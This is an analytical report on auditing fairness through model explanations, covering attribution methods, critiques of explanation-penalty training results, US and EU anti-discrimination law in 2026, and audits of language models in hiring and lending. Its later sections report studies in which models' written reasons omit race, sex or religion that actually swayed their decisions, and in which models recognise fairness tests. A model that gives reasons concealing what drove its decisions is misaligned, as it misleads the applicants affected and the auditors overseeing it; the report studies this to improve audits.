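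Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to tasks such as finding spurious features and advising people on how to get a different decision. They recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model repeatedly. Here, an auditor could raise the applicant's income by $1,000 and see what happens to the score.

The theorems concern one input at a time, so they don't rule out useful comparisons between groups. Suppose a lender uses the first formula for group A and the second for group B. At $70,000, income has the same attribution in both groups, although a raise would help only the applicant from A. But at $65,000, income adds 2.5 points in A and 5 in B. An auditor who compared applicants across a range of incomes would find the difference.

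A finding of equal explanations may also no longer hold after a model is retrained, even if its accuracy stays the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers strongly correlated features, which equally good models can rank in opposite orders. Suppose income and neighbourhood are closely related, and retraining the lender's model moves most of the weight from one to the other. A feature ranking that stays the same must then be wrong about either the old model or the new one, unless it leaves the two features unranked. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof of this result.

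### Training models to have equal explanations

Researchers can also test a measure by training a model to score well on it and checking what else changes. If explanation disparity captured most of what makes a model unfair, reducing it should usually make outcomes fairer too. Popoola and Sheppard ran this test with two measures. FairX penalises GCIG, while the other method penalises Counterfactual Explanation Consistency (CEC), which compares explanations for matched people. The table compares ordinary networks with networks trained with these penalties.

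| Penalty and dataset | Explanation disparity | EO gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCIG, Adult | 0.191 → 0.054 | 0.142 → 0.141 | 0.669 → 0.676 |
| GCIG, German Credit | 0.190 → 0.066 | 0.333 → 0.120 | 0.830 → 0.833 |
| GCIG, Bank Marketing | 0.169 → 0.057 | 0.076 → 0.062 | 0.538 → 0.534 |
| CEC, Adult | 0.478 → 0.083 | 0.124 → 0.062 | 0.678 → 0.656 |
| CEC, German Credit | 0.559 → 0.208 | 0.210 → 0.018 | 0.826 → 0.815 |
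| CEC, HMDA (mortgages) | 0.360 → 0.159 | 0.006 → 0.008 | 0.989 → 0.968 |

The first row is the clearest evidence that equal explanations don't ensure equal outcomes. FairX cut explanation disparity on Adult by 72% but left the EO gap almost unchanged, even though its training also penalised that gap. An existing method for equalising error rates reduced the gap to 0.061 on the same data, while explanation disparity rose to 0.245.

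GCIG can fall without any change in how a model treats the groups, because it compares only the proportions between attributions. Under the lender's four-feature formula, an exactly average applicant has the largest possible distance, 2. If the lender adds savings to the formula, and average savings are the same in both groups but this applicant's are worth 30 points more than average, the distance drops to 0.34. The other four features still have the same weights, and the average score in B is still 4 points below A's. Popoola and Sheppard don't report whether anything like this happened in their networks.

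Their COMPAS results, which probably reflect leaked data, are even less useful. The two disparities reported for the ordinary network, 0.193 and 0.030, differ by a factor of 6.4, but switching between the paper's two ways of scaling attributions could explain a factor of at most 4.2 with 18 features. The lower figure is also below the 0.034 that FairX achieved in the main experiment.

Training against CEC gave more encouraging results on Adult. The explanation disparity and the EO gap both fell, though the AUC also dropped, from 0.907 to 0.876. Popoola and Sheppard also penalised the EO gap in this training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the explanation penalty.

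When the researchers tested the penalties separately on German Credit, the explanation penalty alone reduced the EO gap from 0.262 to exactly zero. They suggest that consistent reasoning naturally leads to fair outcomes, and that procedural fairness may be the more fundamental goal.

There is a simpler explanation. About 70% of the people in German Credit are good risks. A model that approves everyone therefore has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, which gives

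$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 1}{0.7 + 1} = 0.8235.$$

The network trained with the explanation penalty alone has exactly this F1 score. A model that approves everyone also has an EO gap of zero, because its true-positive and false-positive rates are 100% in both groups. The network almost certainly approved everyone in the test, or nearly everyone, so it would have equal error rates however it made its decisions.

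Popoola and Sheppard report near-constant predictions only for strong explanation penalties. They consider moderate penalties safe partly because F1 stays above 0.82, but this is weak evidence because approving everyone in this dataset also scores above 0.82. AUC is more informative because it measures whether good risks get higher scores than bad ones. With both penalties, AUC fell from 0.735 to 0.693, although it varied widely between splits of the data.

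Germino and colleagues warn more generally that a classifier can look fair by predicting the same result for everyone, and can also look accurate if that result is much more common. They train for a high F1 score to avoid this, which works when favourable results are rare but not when 70% of people should get one.

A model that gives everyone the same raw score also has no explanation disparity, because every attribution is zero, but a model that makes the same decision about everyone can still have one if their raw scores differ. If the lender divided all its model's weights by 100 and raised the constant enough to approve every applicant, the proportions between attributions would stay the same, and so would the CEC score. This may be why the network that seems to have approved everyone still had a CEC score of 0.233. The approvals therefore don't explain why the score fell from 0.578.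 The network may have come to rely on features that matched people tend to share, but the published results don't show which features it used.

Popoola and Sheppard also counted how often another method beat theirs on F1, EO gap and CEC at once, and found no such case in 20 trials. But a method with the lowest CEC score can't be beaten on all three, and theirs was trained to minimize CEC. A fairer test would judge the model with a measure it wasn't trained on. In one such test, the network that Germino and colleagues trained only for EDiff did poorly on Wang and colleagues' procedural score.

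### Can explanations certify that a model is fair?

Popoola and Sheppard claim in their survey that "post-hoc explanation methods are structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness." They use "post-hoc" to mean methods that explain a finished model using only its outputs. They argue that two models can give the same outputs for every input an auditor tries but differ on others. The models' explanations would then be identical even if only one model were fair.

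This is right for a finite number of queries. If a model has thirty yes-or-no features, an auditor who tries a million inputs covers less than 0.1% of the possible ones. The auditor can learn a good deal about typical applicants from a random sample, but can't guarantee that the model treats every applicant properly.

The argument does not fully support the formal proposition that an explanation method can produce identical distributions of explanations for a fair and an unfair model. The survey defines fairness by the explanations themselves, so if two models gave every person the same explanation, both would be fair or both would be unfair. The proposition can hold if the overall distributions match but individual explanations differ. However, an auditor who knows people's groups and features can compare much more than the overall distributions.

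The survey also says that an audit of explanations gives "a lower bound on procedural fairness", which would mean that the model is at least that fair, the kind of guarantee the survey says auditors can't have. "A lower bound on unfairness" would make more sense, since the auditor may have missed some. Even that would hold only if none of the disparities the auditor found were false alarms, which a model with one formula for everyone can produce.

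The survey's account of earlier research is unreliable. The introduction says that Anders and colleagues proved in 2020 that no explanation method of a certain kind can reliably separate fair from unfair models, but a later section says they gave specific constructions, not a universal theorem. The survey also credits Begley and colleagues with finding less reliable explanations for minority patients, but their paper is about dividing fairness gaps among features. The argument about untested inputs doesn't depend on either paper.

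Developers can also deliberately make explanations misleading, so matching explanations are weaker evidence when the developer controls what the auditor sees.

Auditors who can see the lender's linear formula can confirm, without testing any applicants, that group isn't an input and that the weights are the same for every possible applicant. They can also see whether there are separate pass marks. Integrated gradients use the model's slopes as well as its outputs, so the survey's proposition doesn't strictly apply to GCIG or CEC. But checking slopes at a limited number of points leaves the same gap as checking outputs.

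A neural network is harder to check because its weights don't form a rule that a person can read. An auditor with full access could still examine the training records, or retrain the network without a suspected proxy and see which decisions change. According to the survey, inspecting weights, training data and internal representations gives stronger guarantees, but some questions would still require assumptions about cause and effect. For example, an auditor can't tell from the inside of the lender's model whether Dana would live in a different neighbourhood if she belonged to group A.

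### Unfairness outside the model

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 175 papers that connect explanations with fairness. It found that many of the claims were vague, lacked a clear account of what fairness requires, or went beyond what the methods could do. It recommends treating explanations as one tool among many. Comparing a model's explanations can't reveal unfairness that lies in the records the model learns from, or in what happens after it makes a decision.

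A model can have equal explanations and still be unfair if it predicts the wrong thing. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used healthcare algorithm that used predicted costs to decide which patients needed extra help. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally sick white patients. A Black and a white patient with the same records could have got the same score for the same reasons, even though the Black patient was sicker. Matching people on the recorded result, as CEC does, wouldn't help, because recorded costs understate Black patients' needs.

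Errors in the inputs can make the fairer model look worse. Suppose women and men have the same real incomes and repay equally often, but the lender's records understate every woman's income by $6,000. If the model awards half a point per thousand dollars of income, each woman loses 3 points. A woman and a man with the same recorded income still get identical explanations. The lender could correct the error by adding 3 points for women, but then sex would have a nonzero attribution. An auditor who compared explanations would flag the corrected model and clear the original.

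Sex is a suppressor variable in this example, which means it doesn't predict repayment by itself but improves the predictions the model makes from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients among the methods that give importance to such variables. A nonzero attribution to sex is therefore not evidence that the model predicts worse repayment for one sex.

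A model can also apply one standard to everyone and still reproduce real disadvantages, such as lower incomes caused by past discrimination. For this reason, Germino and colleagues penalize unequal approval rates during training. They also warn that fairness measures can hide wider problems if people use them without considering the social context.

Finally, the same explanation can be more useful to one person than to another. With a pass mark of 54, Dana is 2 points short, which she could make up with $4,000 more income, $2,000 less debt or another year in her job. Another applicant might get the same list but have a job that ends next month and no savings to pay off debt. Popoola and Sheppard suggest testing explanations with people from the affected groups, to see whether they can identify the main reason for a decision and know how to contest it.

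Contesting a decision also depends on the lender. If Dana's file lists her neighbourhood's default rate as 12% when it is actually 10%, correcting it would add 3 points and get her the loan. Her explanation might help her notice the mistake, but the lender would still have to let her challenge the record and reconsider her application.

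## Would a difference in explanations count as discrimination in law?

Popoola and Sheppard use "Regime B" for cases where a model gives two similar applicants from different groups the same decision for different reasons. They write that this "constitutes disparate treatment under ECOA", the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. They cite no court ruling for the claim, and their reference for the Act is an entry in an encyclopedia of women in American politics. The claim is correct for a lender with separate rules for men and women. But a lender with one rule for everyone can also have many applicants in Regime B, and US law treats that lender quite differently.

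### What a plaintiff has to prove

ECOA prohibits creditors from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age in any aspect of a credit transaction. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 does much the same for employment, though a separate statute covers age. National Mortgage Professional's *Disparate Treatment* lists three classes of discrimination in lending, following a 1994 policy statement by federal agencies.

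Overt discrimination, such as a written policy that sets a higher pass mark for women, is the simplest kind to prove. Without overt evidence, a court may have to infer from the circumstances that a lender treated people differently because of their group. According to *Fair Lending*, a page from the OCC, which regulates national banks, courts regard such treatment as intentional when no credible, nondiscriminatory reason explains it, even if nobody was prejudiced. In employment cases, courts often follow three steps from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The worker presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer offers a lawful reason, and the worker tries to show that the reason is a pretext.

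A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not require a high-school diploma and test scores that excluded far more Black than white applicants unless those requirements were related to the job.

### Where US law stands in December 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". An executive order directs federal agencies but can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so workers can still sue over it.

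Credit law has changed more. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements ECOA through Regulation B. Until April 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, under which a neutral practice that burdened one group more could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. The CFPB then removed this test and stated that the Act does not provide for it (*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). Neutral criteria now break the rule only if they stand in for a protected characteristic and the lender chose or used them to help or harm people on that basis.

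The dispute is mainly about the wording of ECOA. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Supreme Court read this phrase as referring to effects when it allowed disparate-impact claims in *Inclusive Communities* (2015). ECOA has no such phrase. But the Court also allowed these claims under the Fair Housing Act's section on property loans, which lacks the phrase too. The CFPB replies that this section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination counted, and that ECOA has no similar exemption. Opponents of the change also cite a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts could consider the effects of a creditor's practices. Two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and two more have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court later vacated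 one of the first two decisions on other grounds, but it has never ruled on the question.

The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, which also reports a lawsuit in the District of Columbia to overturn it. In a second case, NCLC represents the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers, who sued on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading.

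The change matters most for loans unrelated to housing, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out. Disparate treatment remains illegal everywhere in the table below.

| Decision | Can a plaintiff still claim disparate impact under US law? |
|---|---|
| Hiring and promotion | Yes, under Title VII |
| Home mortgages | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act |
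| Credit cards, car loans and personal loans | Not under the CFPB's reading of ECOA, which courts may reject, but some state laws allow it |

### A model with separate rules for each group

A lender that approves group A on income and group B on job tenure is engaging in disparate treatment, even if the two groups have equal approval rates and equal error rates. The CFPB's official commentary applies the ban on discrimination to "criteria used to evaluate creditworthiness", and makes disparate treatment illegal whether or not the lender consciously intended it.

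Equal approval rates are no defence, because the law protects individuals. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. Although the average was accurate, the Supreme Court held that the policy violated Title VII. Similarly, if a lender rejects a B applicant who earns $70,000 and started work last year, but would have approved an A applicant with the same file, approving other people in B doesn't help the rejected applicant.

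This lender also has 35 applicants in each group whom both rules would approve. They are in Regime B, and the lender judged them by different standards. But they got their loans, so they would struggle to show that they had lost anything. Applicants whose decisions would have changed under the other rule have the best claims.

The ban also covers models that favour a disadvantaged group. Wang and colleagues found that training for demographic parity can produce such models, and a lender whose model favoured a racial group in this way would be giving applicants points for their race. ECOA makes an exception for special credit programmes that serve people who would otherwise struggle to borrow, but the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* notes that the 2026 rule stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. In employment, Title VII has explicitly prohibited different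 cutoff scores by race or sex on job-related tests since 1991. It would therefore be illegal to set separate pass marks for a hiring test, which is a standard method for equalising error rates.

Age is a partial exception, so an auditor who finds a nonzero attribution for age in a credit model has not necessarily found a violation. ECOA allows a scoring system to consider age if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound", but under Regulation B the system cannot give applicants aged 62 or over a worse value than it gives the most favoured younger group. An attribution measured from the average applicant can hide a breach of this rule. Suppose the average applicant gets 5 points for age, a 70-year-old gets 6, and 40-year-olds, the most favoured younger group, get 10. The 70-year-old's attribution is +1, which looks like an advantage, but the system breaches the rule because it gives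 them 4 points fewer than the 40-year-olds.

### One formula with a proxy

The first lender in this report uses one formula for everybody, and the neighbourhood default rate lowers the average B applicant's score by 6 points relative to the average A applicant's. There is no overt discrimination, since the model has no input for race. Whether this is disparate treatment depends on why the lender uses that rate.

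Attributions can't show why the lender chose the feature. The gap would be 6 points whether the lender wanted to predict repayment or to have fewer customers from B. Internal emails would be better evidence, as would a test showing that the feature barely improves the model's predictions. Even a lender that ran an explanation audit, saw the gap and kept the feature would not necessarily have the required intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court held that knowing a policy will harm women is different from adopting it in order to harm them.

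Attributions are more useful in a disparate-impact case. Under *Inclusive Communities*, a plaintiff who relies on a statistical gap must identify the policy that causes it. Measuring how much each feature contributes to the gap in scores would help a mortgage applicant do this. If the neighbourhood's record contributes to the gap, the lender could argue that it is a valid measure of risk, and the applicant could look for a less harmful feature that predicts risk as well.

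The law is less clear when the features' effects cancel out and the groups have equal approval rates. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black employees failed a written test more often than white employees, but the employer promoted so many of the Black employees who passed that Black candidates had the higher promotion rate overall. The Supreme Court ruled that this did not excuse the test. But failing the test ended a candidate's chances, whereas a loan applicant can make up for a bad neighbourhood score with low debt. A court might therefore treat the lender's whole formula as the practice in question, and that formula has no disparate impact on approvals.

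Now that fewer plaintiffs can rely on outcomes, someone refused a credit card has a greater need for evidence about how the model works, but comparing attributions provides little evidence of intent. In the comments that the CFPB summarises, an industry commenter noted that evidence of impact could still help to prove disparate treatment, for example when a lender adopts a neutral policy for a discriminatory reason or applies it inconsistently. Critics of the rule replied that intent is especially hard to prove for automated models, and both points seem right.

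Other commenters asked the CFPB to state that statistical imbalances alone can't establish disparate treatment. The agency declined, saying courts are better placed to judge what evidence is enough. A gap in attributions is also a statistical imbalance, so courts would presumably judge whether it is enough too.

### One formula with less stable explanations

Suppose the lender applies one formula and one explanation method to everybody, but B's explanations change more when the inputs change slightly. This is not disparate treatment, because the lender has not treated anyone differently because of race. Disparate impact would fit better, but the CFPB no longer recognises such claims under ECOA.

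An applicant with a bad explanation may have a simpler complaint that does not depend on which group they belong to. Under Regulation B, as the CFPB's commentary explains, a creditor must disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* adds that a lender can't just cite its internal policies or a failing score. The reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender scored. If the lender writes its notices with LIME, and LIME lists a feature that the model barely uses, the notice is wrong whether the applicant is from group A or group B.

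The commentary suggests how to pick the reasons for a scoring system. One acceptable method is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. For a linear model, these are the factors with the most negative attributions when the average applicant is the reference input. If the pass mark were 54, Dana's notice would list her neighbourhood's default rate (−6) and then her income (−4). Another acceptable method compares her with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, which could produce a different list. So the law accepts more than one reference input, and two correct notices for the same person can differ.

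Notices contain much less information than an attribution does. A lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an application", according to commentary quoted by America's Credit Unions, and may write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. Still, a regulator that collected many notices could find a good reason to inspect a model. For example, the lender with two rules would cite income to all 50 people it refused in A and job tenure to all 50 in B, including the 35 in each group who were weak on both. But successful applicants don't get a list of reasons, so notices can't reveal different reasoning behind two approvals, which is the case that Popoola and Sheppard illustrate.

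### The European Union

EU law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which covers employment as well as goods and services, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Other directives draw the same distinction for sex. The words "less favourably" are a problem for the claim about Regime B, because an applicant who gets the same loan on the same terms for a different reason may not have been treated worse.

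The Court of Justice considered a neighbourhood proxy in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015). An electricity company had put its meters about six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read, but at normal height elsewhere. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin, and could still be indirect discrimination if not. A European lender that used neighbourhood default rates could therefore be challenged on either ground, while under the CFPB's rule a US car lender could be challenged only for direct discrimination.

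A claimant in the EU also needs less evidence at first, because once the facts suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove that there was none. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything could count towards the initial suspicion of discrimination. A large gap between matched applicants' explanations might count too, though the lender could rebut it by showing that the matches were poor.

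People have a growing right to explanations of decisions made about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled that EU data protection law entitled her to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the details are trade secrets must give them to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person can see. The woman could learn from such an explanation whether a higher income would have helped her, but not whether it would have helped a man more.

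Article 86 of the EU's AI Act has the same limit. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. Credit scoring and recruitment count as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like these. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so a delay in the rules that define them could postpone the right in practice.

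## Do the written reasons of language models reveal unequal treatment?

In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated by race, sex and age. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) calls it the first case of its kind to target algorithmic hiring decisions broadly. Employers also increasingly screen applicants with large language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text. These models can process a whole résumé instead of a row of numbers, and can write reasons for their decisions.

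An auditor could compare three kinds of explanation between groups: the reasons the model writes, estimates of how much each word in a résumé influenced the output, and measurements of the model's internal activity. Written reasons are the easiest to collect. The auditor can submit the same résumé under two names, one more common among Black Americans and one more common among white Americans, and check whether the reasons differ or mention race.

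### Reasons that leave out the name

Early evidence on written reasons was discouraging. According to Veldanda's summary in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models often justified stereotype-driven answers without mentioning the stereotype. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) gives an example in which models were asked whether a man or a woman was acting calmly. Gender swayed Claude's answer in line with the stereotype that women are unreasonable, and GPT-3.5's in the opposite direction. Neither model's explanations ever mentioned gender.

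In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models' hiring decisions by putting different names on real résumés from IT workers. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With a short prompt, interview rates barely differed by race or sex. When they added realistic details, such as text from Meta's careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

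Karvonen and Marks then searched the written reasons for mentions of race or sex, by keyword and with another language model, and found none. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, in a setting where it chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, but neither appeared in its reasoning.

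Asking for reasons can also change the decision. With Meta's text in the prompt, three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned with the top-10% instruction. An auditor who asks for reasons may be studying different decisions from the ones an employer gets without asking.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for unstated factors, which affect a model's decisions but are rarely cited in its reasoning. One language model suggests factors that might matter and writes two versions of each application, with and without the factor. The model under audit then decides on both. The method flags a factor as unstated if it shifts decisions significantly but the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

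The audit covered seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on hiring, loans and university admissions. The flagged factors shifted acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every flagged gender effect favoured women, and every flagged race or ethnicity effect favoured minorities. To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour or penalise certain factors, either secretly or openly. The method found 85% of the secret biases and correctly flagged none of the open ones.

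In one loan example, two applications differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, but together they show two standards. The auditor already knew from the decisions, however, that the model had treated the applications differently. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved people with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

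Grok 4.1 Fast discussed race more openly in its responses than the other models did. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok sometimes mentioned the factor only to dismiss it as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method counts a dismissal as a citation, so it would miss a model whose explanations regularly denied using race but which used it anyway.

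Searching for prejudiced statements wouldn't solve this problem either. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) classified 27,308 pieces of written reasoning by five models on tests of gender bias and found that logically sound reasoning could still end in a biased answer.

### What changing the name can catch

In these hiring and loan experiments, a test of decisions found a bias that did not appear in the explanations. The usual argument for auditing explanations is the reverse, that outcome tests can miss unequal reasoning.

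The two findings are compatible because they come from different tests. Demographic parity and equalized odds compare groups of different people, while the name-change test compares two decisions about the same application. It resembles EDiff, except that the auditor compares decisions instead of attributions. The copies are also more believable, because a résumé with a different name usually describes someone who could exist.

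However, like EDiff, changing only the name misses unequal treatment based on proxies. Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés without names, adding an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. Open models favoured the candidates from Black colleges. An auditor who changed only the name would keep the college the same in both versions and miss this. *Beyond the Name* (2026) warns that models can recover demographic information from de-identified résumés.

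The direction of bias has also changed over time. Gao and colleagues gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name. A selection of their results follows, where a positive gap means that the model chose to interview more candidates with typically white names:

| Model | Gap in interview rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 |
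| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 (not significant) |

No model released since 2024 significantly favoured white names. The models answered with a single word, so this audit needed no explanations at all.

Later in 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. They could have missed small gaps, since they could not reliably detect the smallest disparities they planted as a check.

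A model might behave well only because the test is obvious. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what the undisguised tests had been for, the models identified a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They did so 2% of the time for disguised tests, where candidates also differed in quality, and there was still no detectable gap. The minimal prompts are a stronger reason for caution, because Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias until they added realistic details.

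Name audits need a null score too, because a language model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a clinical system that changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of identical prompts. In the paper's own audit of 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons between patients was significant after correction. But the share of responses that gave the same reference patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models and settings.

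GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers for 1,396 of Gao and colleagues' pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Random differences should favour each group about equally often, so chance can't plausibly explain this imbalance.

The format of the question can also create false alarms. In 41,717 paired comparisons, *Beyond the Name* found that making a model choose between two candidates could produce a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, meaning the model picked one group 39% as often as the other. The format and the order of the candidates caused this gap, rather than their group.

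### Comparing the wording of reasons

An auditor can check whether a model gives one group shorter, vaguer or harsher reasons, even if those reasons never mention a protected attribute. Veldanda gave five models 80 pairs of prompts about hiring, medicine, credit and law. The prompts in each pair differed only in the person's apparent group. All eight measures of wording, including length, tone and reading level, showed significant differences, with p-values below $10^{-62}$.

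These p-values mean very little because Veldanda ignored the direction of each difference and tested whether its typical size was above zero. Sizes can't be negative, so almost any variation would pass, including variation between two men with different names. Veldanda made no comparison within groups to provide a null score.

The signed differences are more useful. Explanations for women were 17.3 words longer on average than those for men, and explanations for Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians. Four of the 25 signed comparisons were significant, when about one would be expected by chance, and none of the four concerned race. The result for Muslims comes from only eight pairs of prompts. Each prompt also included the decision, so the explanations justify a decision the model was given and can't show how it would make one itself.

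*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) used a better design. Four older models wrote nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés whose names signalled eight combinations of race and sex. The researchers ran every pairing of résumé and name twice, which showed how much the wording changed when the name stayed the same. The summaries' average length differed between groups by less than one word, and their average tone hardly differed.

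Larger differences appeared in a small share of cases, mostly in the final sentence, which assessed the candidate's fit for the job. For one chief executive role, Llama cited "the ability to direct staff" when the résumé had an Asian woman's name and "staff management" when the same résumé had a Black man's name.

Nghiem and colleagues then had other language models score candidates. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the final sentence, no group had a consistent advantage, but changing the name reversed a pass-or-fail decision in 8.8% of pairs, compared with 5.6% when it read the résumé itself. Most of this instability was not specific to race or sex, since a rerun with the same name also changed the wording a lot in 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name did.

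### Attributions over words

Attribution methods can treat each word, or piece of a word, as a feature. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* checks whether the words with the highest attributions are the ones that people marked as relevant, then averages the agreement within each group. This compares the quality of explanations, but comparing their content is harder because résumés, unlike rows in a table, have no shared columns. "Led six people" and "managed a team of six" describe the same experience, but someone has to decide to count them together.

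Using one résumé with two names avoids this difficulty, but the result depends on the reference input. If the auditor uses integrated gradients with the other name's version as the reference, the shared words get zero because they don't differ from the reference. The name then gets the entire difference in score, so the auditor has only repeated the name test. If the reference is a blank text, shared words can get different attributions under the two names. For example, if "managed" adds 3 points under one name and 1 under the other, the model may be giving the same experience different weight, though the limits of attributions on tabular data apply here too.

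*Rule of Thumb* (2026) explains how GPT-4.1-nano picked out IT workers from a set of résumés. Its explanation can assign importance to race, gender and political orientation even though the model saw only a summary of each résumé. An importance score for race would show that race is associated with selection, but not that the model used race.

An auditor can also estimate how much weight the model gives each attribute from its decisions on many profiles. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that a model gave gender and ethnicity very little weight overall, but its scoring still varied with them. Larger effects in opposite directions can average out to a small weight.

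### Reading the model's internal activity

One could argue that written reasons are the wrong explanations to compare, and that auditors should look inside the network instead. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers called activations, which it transforms layer by layer. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) sketches a tool for comparing the activations that two matched résumés produce. It warns that a model can detect a demographic trait without using it.

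Karvonen and Marks got around this problem by changing the activations. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and about white people, and took the difference between the averages as a "race direction", $u$, scaled to length 1. They then found the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along that direction and changed each activation $v$ to

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u.$$

Every résumé now has the same value, $b$, along the race direction. They did the same for sex.

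In four open models, this edit cut the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit also reduced the bias towards candidates from Black colleges, although the researchers had found the race direction using different texts. This is good evidence that an internal signal for race contributed to the gaps, which the written reasons had not revealed. But the edit requires access to the network's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could not apply it to the commercial models.

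A model's internal activations can also differ between groups when its decisions are equal. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave the open model Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with typically Black or white names. It approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with white names, but the average difference between its activations for the two groups grew through most of the network. Adding 40 times this difference to the middle layers turned nearly all the tested approvals for applicants with white names into refusals.

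Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that fair outputs can mask biased internals, but their use of a multiplier weakens the evidence for this. In the middle of the network, the difference was only about 1% as large as the activations, and the researchers scaled it up to about 40% before adding it. An ordinary change of name produces the difference at its natural size, and this barely changed approvals. The experiment therefore shows that someone could make the model discriminate, but not that it already does. A control that used names from the same racial group had much less effect, though perhaps partly because those differences were smaller before scaling.

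Finding where a model represents race is also difficult. Tripathy and Buckmann tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, but found no feature that corresponded to race. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that racial and ethnic concepts were spread over many internal units, which may explain this result.

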